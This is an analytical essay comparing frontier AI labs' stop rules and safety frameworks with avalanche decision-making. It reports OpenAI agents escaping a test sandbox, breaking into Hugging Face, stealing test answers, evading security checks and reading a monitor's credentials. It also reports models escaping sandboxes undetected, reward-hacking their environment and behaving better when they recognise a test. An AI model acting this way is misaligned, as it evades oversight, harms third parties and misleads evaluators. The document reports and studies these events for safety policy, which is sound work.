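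Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so the calculation can't establish which side of the threshold the company was on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

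On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". Both can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

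Relying on forecasts makes sense here because, as Zinner points out, by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. This delay is a form of wicked feedback, and a rule that required proof would often take effect too late. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts.

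Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its own plans for ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review. It doesn't require a pause unless Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all those close behind are careful.

### A turnaround time moved, or a bad rule corrected?

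Climbers sometimes have good reason to change a rule. Munter, for example, dropped his wedge test when it proved unsafe. A revision by itself is therefore little evidence of summit fever, and some details of Anthropic's revision suggest summit fever while others suggest a good reason.

Several facts support the view that Anthropic corrected a bad rule:

- It changed the policy in public and explained why, before its models had reached the higher levels.
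- The trouble with reading the thresholds was real. It had shown up with biology in 2025, and METR's near-tie in 2026 was another instance.
- Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and in 2025 it turned on ASL-3 without proof that its model needed them.
- Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, which makes a last-minute loss of nerve less likely.
- The company still stops sometimes when no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a halt to general releases in November.

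The declaration of 10 November also fits Karnofsky's argument that a lab will be more honest about a threshold if crossing it has milder consequences. But it is weak evidence, because the models had improved a great deal since February and a company can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic began selling shares nine days after the declaration, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

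The case that Anthropic moved its turnaround time rests first on when it revised its policy. It narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing the first model that needed it, and withdrew the promise to pause when its leaders thought the next thresholds might be two years away or less. It also reworded the research threshold a week before METR thinks its models may have crossed it. Since May 2025, most of the duties it has added concern reporting and oversight, while most of those it has removed would have required it to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy is supposed to restrain, propose these revisions, although the board must approve them.

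The comparison with Munter also counts against Anthropic on one point. Munter had a record of failures to learn from, and he replaced his test with a calculation that any skier can do and any companion can check. Anthropic met ASL-3 in time for Claude Opus 4, so its promise had never caused an unnecessary pause. It dropped the promise because of what it would lose by keeping it, which is the same reason a climber has for ignoring a 2 p.m. turnaround time. Anthropic's replacement depends on evidence about rivals that it often won't have and outsiders usually can't see.

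The two readings fit different parts of the policy. Anthropic had good grounds for rewriting thresholds it could not measure, even if the timing was sometimes suspicious. Withdrawing the promise to pause is closer to moving the turnaround time, because it removed the consequence of crossing a threshold without making the threshold easier to measure. That could still be the right decision if pausing alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers, but it means the policy no longer protects the company against its own version of summit fever.

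Anthropic may yet replace its pause commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development in its October roadmap, reasoning that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

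## Competitor clauses and voluntary delays at frontier labs

A competitor clause makes a lab's safeguards depend partly on what other labs do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each written one into a safety framework. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the second half of 2026 while their rivals kept working.

### What the other frameworks allow

The table compares the versions that four companies published in 2025. Labs revise these documents often, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

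| Framework | What triggers a stop | Who decides | What a rival's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At High capability, no release without adequate safeguards. At Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | At a "critical capability level", no general release until the company approves a written safety case | A corporate governance body | Google may decline to adopt the protocols if other developers don't adopt similar ones |
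| Meta, February 2025 | At high risk, no release. At critical risk, no further development | Senior leadership | A model is critical only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical limits for release, such as how often a model answers restricted biology questions | Staff assigned to each risk | No clause as explicit as OpenAI's |

OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

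The reasoning is that an attacker who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But several labs may apply it at once. Suppose three labs have safeguards worth 8 on a ten-point scale, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. Each of the three could drop to 4 and truthfully call itself more protective than the fourth. Attackers would then have four weakly protected models to try instead of one, even though each of the three labs had judged its own change harmless. The duty to announce the change is probably the best protection, because it at least lets outsiders see what is happening.

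Meta's clause can take effect without an announcement or a revision to the framework. If a rival's model already gives the same help with a weapon, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables the attack, so the threshold for stopping development no longer applies. Google's clause is the broadest, since it could apply to any of the protocols and doesn't specify how many other developers would have to decline to adopt them.

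At all four companies, people inside the company make the final decision. OpenAI's arrangements became less clear in 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Some outside experts thought the models might have crossed the Critical threshold in OpenAI's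 framework, but the company did not confirm this.

On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra, and was pausing some of the work on it (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). By 18 August it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and its largest training run. It announced the rewrite of its framework the same day. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

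A pause threshold did slow a lab down, and OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the stop was partial. It was also short, with versions of Astra on general release by November, because the April 2025 framework requires a halt only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards.

Like some of Anthropic's revisions, OpenAI's rewrite looks awkwardly timed. OpenAI says that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That may well be true, but OpenAI has also just reached its highest threshold, which is when a company has the most to gain from changing it.

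The lasting delay may come from a new safeguard. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires software that checks a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed. If computing power limits the work, training that would have taken 30 weeks takes 36, a six-week delay without anyone ordering a pause.

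OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

### The July statement

A week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,100 signatures by that afternoon and later reached 1,386. The statement says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

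The signatories want a pause to be possible later, but their statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. The famous names make support among ordinary staff look broader than it was. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* cites a count made on the first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

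| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

People who didn't sign within hours may still have agreed, and many of those staff have nothing to do with training models.

The most common complaint was that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. This complaint is weak against an engineer, whose employer would carry on without them, but stronger against Amodei, who runs a lab. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) makes the related criticism that founders and chief scientists proposed neither a date nor draft criteria for slowing down, though they had the standing to do so.

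Other critics thought the request was dangerous. Some saw it as established companies using the government to hold back newcomers. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that a global body would restrain the United States without restraining China. Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement, but on the day it came out, the company's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued instead that wide access to powerful AI protects people from a future run by a few companies and governments (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

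Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the joint statement was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with that wording but thinks it would have lost many signatures.

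How much the proposed tools could achieve depends on what kind of race this is. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares it to a game in which each player gains by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to stop together. In such a game, an agreement needs penalties because each side gains by breaking it. But a lab that fears the race itself might gladly slow down if it were sure its rivals were slowing too. It would mainly need proof, which inspections or data centre monitoring could supply. Many of the signatories' comments suggest that their labs are like this, though companies may not act in line with what their employees say in public.

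### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several restrictions on Anthropic's own work. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it had time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

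Some press reports conflate these restrictions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but they apply to pretraining.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
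| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | More testing, monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | The date |

Models already on sale, including the two that Anthropic released on 9 November, stayed available. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

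The public conditions for resuming pretraining are vague. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders therefore know who will decide and roughly when, but not which tests the model's training methods must pass or what kind of thief the security must withstand. A climbing party with a similar rule would turn back when its leader felt it was late, rather than at a set time. Only the 14-day wait has a fixed length, and outsiders could check it only if they knew when training had finished.

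The same vagueness makes it hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter called Archimedes on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the reassigned researchers as a real sacrifice. They could both be right. The public can't check, but outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to, because Anthropic has given them access similar to an employee's.

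### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. This argument appeals to something like scarcity, though nobody has measured whether fear of losing a lead distorts a lab's judgement.

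The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei also says in a footnote that smaller-scale work will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

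The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Amodei's six weeks is the delay to one training run, so it is the better guide to how the delay might affect Anthropic, its customers and its investors. Lifland's two or three days is an estimate of how much later the world would face dangerous AI as a result, and it comes from a model with many uncertain inputs.

Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be. If 100 people spend the six weeks on security and alignment, they do more than 11 person-years of work. That work could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date, but without a published standard, nobody outside the lab can judge what it achieved.

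In the same forecasting model, the 14-day wait postpones automation by more than the six-week delay does, because it applies to every new generation of AI models. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait in place throughout the period of rapid automation would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used this forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Because the two sets of results share a forecasting model, their agreement adds little confidence.

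Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock's figure for a 60-day wait is 126 days, or about a third of a year. Earlier in the autumn, however, Amodei had written that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two".

The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the labs to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the new essay, he changed the offer to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI from the start of runaway progress to a decisive level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days.

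More fundamentally, Lifland doubts that a delay of weeks can help at all. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with confidence, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Much of their dispute over six weeks comes from this difference. Short delays at the right moments could be enough if the missing safeguards need a few months of engineering, but would hardly matter if they need a decade of science.

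Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). There were rumours that weekend of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company, so we can't conclude from the rise that investors liked the delay. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that markets will always force a lab to keep going. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems can become, but they did not announce a matching delay.

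### Can anyone else order a stop?

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, and most of the rules that now apply to frontier labs let the company decide whether to delay.

| Rule | What it asks of a lab | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents | No. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
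| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | No. The state can seek fines |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Go ahead only if the lab judges the risks acceptable | Not by itself, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Work with outside evaluators embedded in the company, or take similar steps | No. The commitments are voluntary |

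Under SB 53, California can take a lab to court for breaking its own framework, for example by continuing past a threshold at which it had said it would halt. But the lab chooses the threshold and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A lab that lowers its safeguards under its own competitor clause would still be following its framework. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor replaced this ban with an approach close to California's.

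The EU has the strongest formal power over frontier labs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed its code of practice in full, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act applies to all five companies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it would struggle to stop a training run in the United States.

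According to Amodei, the White House accord encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such an evaluator could tell a board that the company was ignoring its own threshold, but the company would still decide whether to proceed. None of the frameworks currently guarantees that a board would be told.

The US government has nevertheless held back models, using other powers. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency. Officials haven't published the threshold for stopping a release, so labs can't plan around it.

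Amodei wants a law that would let the government block both releases and internal training when the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power. He expects bitter disputes because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but he prefers such disputes to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

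David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warns that requiring approval, as the US does for medicines, could lose the US the AI race. He told Fox Business that the American lead is six to nine months and "every month counts" (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). On Gould and Bostock's estimate, a compulsory 60-day wait would use up roughly half to two thirds of that lead if China kept its pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, doubt that China would keep its pace. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the US would leave them with less to copy. How much a delay would shorten the lead therefore depends on how far Chinese labs rely on American ones, which nobody has measured well.

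## Where lab decisions resemble mountain decisions and where they differ

The case for giving frontier labs stop rules like those used in the mountains rests on five claims:

1. Past safe outcomes teach decision-makers too little about the danger.
2. Familiarity, goal commitment, rivals' behaviour and scarcity shift their judgement.
3. A rule set earlier judges better than people do at the time.
4. People will follow the rule.
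5. Stopping lowers the total risk.

A lab could accept the first four claims and still be right to continue if stopping would not lower the total risk. In the mountains, stopping clearly lowers the risk, because a party that turns back is safer whatever anyone else does.

Writers on AI already argue by analogy. Häggström compared the labs to a car in fog, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) disputes comparisons that the essayist Scott Alexander used to defend backing the less bad of two companies in a race. Avalanche accidents do not seem to be a common analogy.

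### Clean records and missed warnings

A skier can cross a slope all winter, with a 1-in-200 chance of an avalanche each time, and learn almost nothing about the risk. Labs have a shorter record to learn from. Suppose they had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 5% chance of one, there would still have been about a 1-in-20 chance of no catastrophe (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 60 safe releases could not firmly rule out a risk that high. They would be even weaker evidence about the next model, which can do things the earlier ones could not.

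Labs have one advantage because computers keep logs of near misses, whereas a slope that nearly slid usually looks like any other. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of whether a lab uses those logs. The sequence below comes from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards. "Agents" are AI models working through tasks by themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
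|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found |
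| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | | Agents got out through a different flaw, and the events leading to the break-in began |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

As at Castle Peak, some people seem to have accepted a hazard and others never recognised it. The responders in June knew that agents were passing messages and moving around the network, and they let the test run. When testing resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why those messages mattered. Better reporting inside the company could have helped the leaders, but the responders already had the information.

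We know about these alerts because a break-in followed. The weakness of all accident data is that it leaves out the times when nothing went wrong. Without a count of similar alerts that weren't followed by a break-in, nobody can tell whether letting the June test continue was careless or normal.

The feedback also went wrong in a second way that it couldn't on a mountain, because a slope doesn't learn from the people who cross it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. So while staff watched weeks pass without serious harm, training may have been making that harm more likely.

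Avalanche researchers have hundreds of accident reports, many of them by investigators who had no part in the accident, while labs have very few. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research examined what the agents had done. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. The interviews matter most for studying go or no-go decisions, because a transcript of the agents' behaviour can't show why the person on call let the test go on.

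### What sways the people who decide

In avalanche research, the evidence is best for the influence of familiarity on decisions, thinner for goal commitment, and weak for social proof and scarcity. The evidence from labs is mostly testimony, and it rarely separates one influence from another.

OpenAI describes the work that led to the break-in as "routine testing", and by late June its agents had been misbehaving in the same environment for weeks. An investigator using McCammon's list would mark familiarity as a factor. But an engineer following the normal procedure for a minor alert could also have advised letting the test run.

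There is better evidence for time pressure. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of a 2024 news article, quotes an unnamed OpenAI representative who admitted that the company had squeezed its safety review of GPT-4o into one week and said this was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said the launch had not cut corners. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release. Goal commitment could explain short reviews, but so could the rising cost of computing power, which the Axios article mentions, or fear of a rival's launch.

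Rivals affect labs and skiers differently. A skier who follows someone else's tracks may be mistaking them for evidence that the slope is safe, but a lab that speeds up because a rival has done so may not be making a mistake, since coming second could lose it customers, staff and influence. Scarcity differs too, because fresh snow is a small reward that people may overvalue in the moment, while a lead in AI could be as valuable as the labs think. Where the pressure comes from a real incentive, teaching executives about heuristic traps won't remove it, but an agreement with the rival might.

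There is still room for self-deception. Amodei describes a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading lab can pull others towards better safety practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes the company's record justifies the approach. But the strategy gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay in front, which it would want to do for commercial reasons anyway. Outsiders can't tell which reason drove a particular decision, and insiders may not always be able to either.

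*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, and warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. These accounts show that some well-placed people are alarmed. But they are biased in the opposite direction from McCammon's sample, which included only parties that went on, because resignations come only from people who wanted to stop.

A proper test would need a list of planned releases, including those a lab postponed or cancelled. For each one, researchers would count the safety findings still unresolved on the day of the decision, much as McCammon counted hazard signs. They could then check whether labs accepted more unresolved findings just after a rival's launch. Labs hold most of the records this test would need.

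### Rules without base rates or a bulletin

Rules work reasonably well on snow because the relation between danger level, steepness and accidents holds from one winter to the next. Degraeuwe and colleagues could test Munter's method against records of accidents and ordinary tours. There has been no AI catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so no one can calculate how often a given threshold would have prevented one.

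Informed people differ widely on how dangerous AI is. In a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, but calls the figure very approximate. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Avalanche experts also disagree, by about a factor of ten for a slope at Considerable danger, but accident data can show whose estimate is closer.

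Skiers also get a danger rating from forecasters who have no clients on the mountain. At Frog Lake, the guides could compare their own forecast with the Sierra Avalanche Center's. Labs set the levels in their own frameworks, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, and decide for themselves when a model has reached one. Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent to an avalanche centre, but they depend on the labs for access, and nobody publishes a regular rating that covers every lab.

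These gaps weaken the claim that people judge better when they set a rule in advance. They are calmer and have less at stake than they would on the day, which is the advantage climbers seek, but they also know less. A rule about slope angle written in 1992 still applies because snow hasn't changed, whereas Anthropic found within three years that it could not use some of its own thresholds.

The argument for deciding early is stronger for rules about a lab's own safeguards, which it can inspect, than for rules about the abilities of a model it hasn't built. To set a threshold such as "able to help make a biological weapon", someone has to predict how future models will fail and how to measure those failures. A rule such as "no dangerous test without live monitoring" doesn't require that prediction, and would have made sense in 2023 as well as in 2026.

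### Testing a model that recognises the test

Snow behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A snow pit dug in one place may not represent the rest of the slope, but ten pits give more reliable evidence than one.

AI models often recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though considering this is weaker than believing it. Models also don't always mention what they have noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

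There is evidence that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so tests can make them look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

Suppose, for example, that a model does something harmful in 0.5% of the tasks it identifies as likely tests and in 5% of all other tasks. If it identifies 96% of an evaluation's tasks as likely tests, the evaluators will see a rate of about 0.7% (0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5%). If it identifies no tasks in ordinary use as likely tests, the rate there will be 5%, about seven times higher. Running the evaluation ten thousand times instead of a hundred would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The error shrinks if the model identifies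 tasks as likely tests just as often in ordinary use, but then its good behaviour depends on it continuing to do so, which could change.

Monitoring a model as it works, the obvious alternative to testing it, is also getting harder. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of AISI's findings, describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

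Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the model can do more of the work without writing it down. In another AISI test, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes.

At Hugging Face, agents interfered with detection in a real incident rather than a laboratory exercise. The Next Web reports that they evaded automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, and that inside OpenAI they read the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Stop rules for avalanche terrain don't have to account for a hazard that interferes with detection.

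### Whether labs obey their own rules

Rob Hall's turnaround time failed on Everest because he could ignore it, while guides generally respect a run list that they drew up together that morning. Labs have a short and mixed record. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had ever required a pause. OpenAI slowed down when Astra approached the Critical threshold, but it began rewriting the framework within days.

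In August 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted each company's past promise to stop, and asked them to "stand by your words". His letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, quoted Anthropic's 2023 wording, which the company had dropped six months before the letter. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had just locked down its model Astra but had no interest in an extended pause, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release Astra soon.

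AISI offers a cleaner example. During one of its own cybersecurity tests, agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a rethink of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. But AISI sells no models and has no rival to beat, so it loses far less by stopping than a lab would.

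This suggests that labs, like skiers, will keep their rules when they have to give up fairly little to do so. The change at Anthropic may also affect other companies. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs. If they do, they will resemble skiers who follow someone else's tracks.

### When stopping passes the risk to a rival

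If a lab stops, a less careful competitor may continue the same dangerous work. Whether that makes stopping a mistake depends on the numbers, and a simple hypothetical example shows which ones matter.

Suppose two labs are racing to build a very powerful model, and only the first to succeed can cause a catastrophe. Our lab's model carries a 4% risk, or 1% if the lab pauses to improve its safeguards. The rival has a 40% chance of being first, and the pause raises this to 60%. If the rival's risk is *r*, the total risk is

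- without the pause: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4*r* = 2.4% + 0.4*r*;
- with the pause: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6*r* = 0.4% + 0.6*r*.

The pause lowers the total risk only if the rival's risk, *r*, is below 10%, because 0.2*r* must be less than 2%. If the rival's risk is 4%, the same as our lab's before the pause, the pause cuts the total from 4% to 2.8%, even though the rival now probably wins. If the rival's risk is 20%, the pause raises the total from 10.4% to 12.4%.

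The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | The pause lowers total risk if the rival's risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The pause raises the rival's chance of being first only to 45% | 37% |
| The pause raises it to 80% | 5.5% |
| The pause cuts our lab's risk only to 3% | 6% |
| The pause leads the rival to cut its own risk by a tenth | About 14% |
| The pause leads the rival to cut its own risk by a third | Any level |

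The last row is the most important. If stopping persuades the rival to be even moderately more careful, it can be worth doing however dangerous the rival is. The result also depends heavily on assuming that only the first lab matters. If both labs will release their models anyway and each can cause harm, as with help for a cyberattack, our lab's pause removes three percentage points of risk and which lab goes first hardly matters.

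This calculation can also mislead two careful labs at once. Suppose both have a true risk of 4%, but each believes the other's is 15%. Each concludes that pausing would raise the total risk, so neither pauses and the total stays at 4%. It would have fallen to 2.8% if one had paused, and to 1% if both had paused for the same time, since their order would not have changed. A lab that thinks it is the responsible one should therefore ask whether its rival is making the same calculation.

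This resembles the dispute that broke out in November 2026 over "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy Alexander opposes. Pace quotes him as preferring a pause that everyone agrees to, governments included, or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants to keep open a fallback that *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes, in which the careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their models safer, and release them at the last possible moment. Vitalik objects that this amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering version, in which one side accelerates because it trusts itself with the result.

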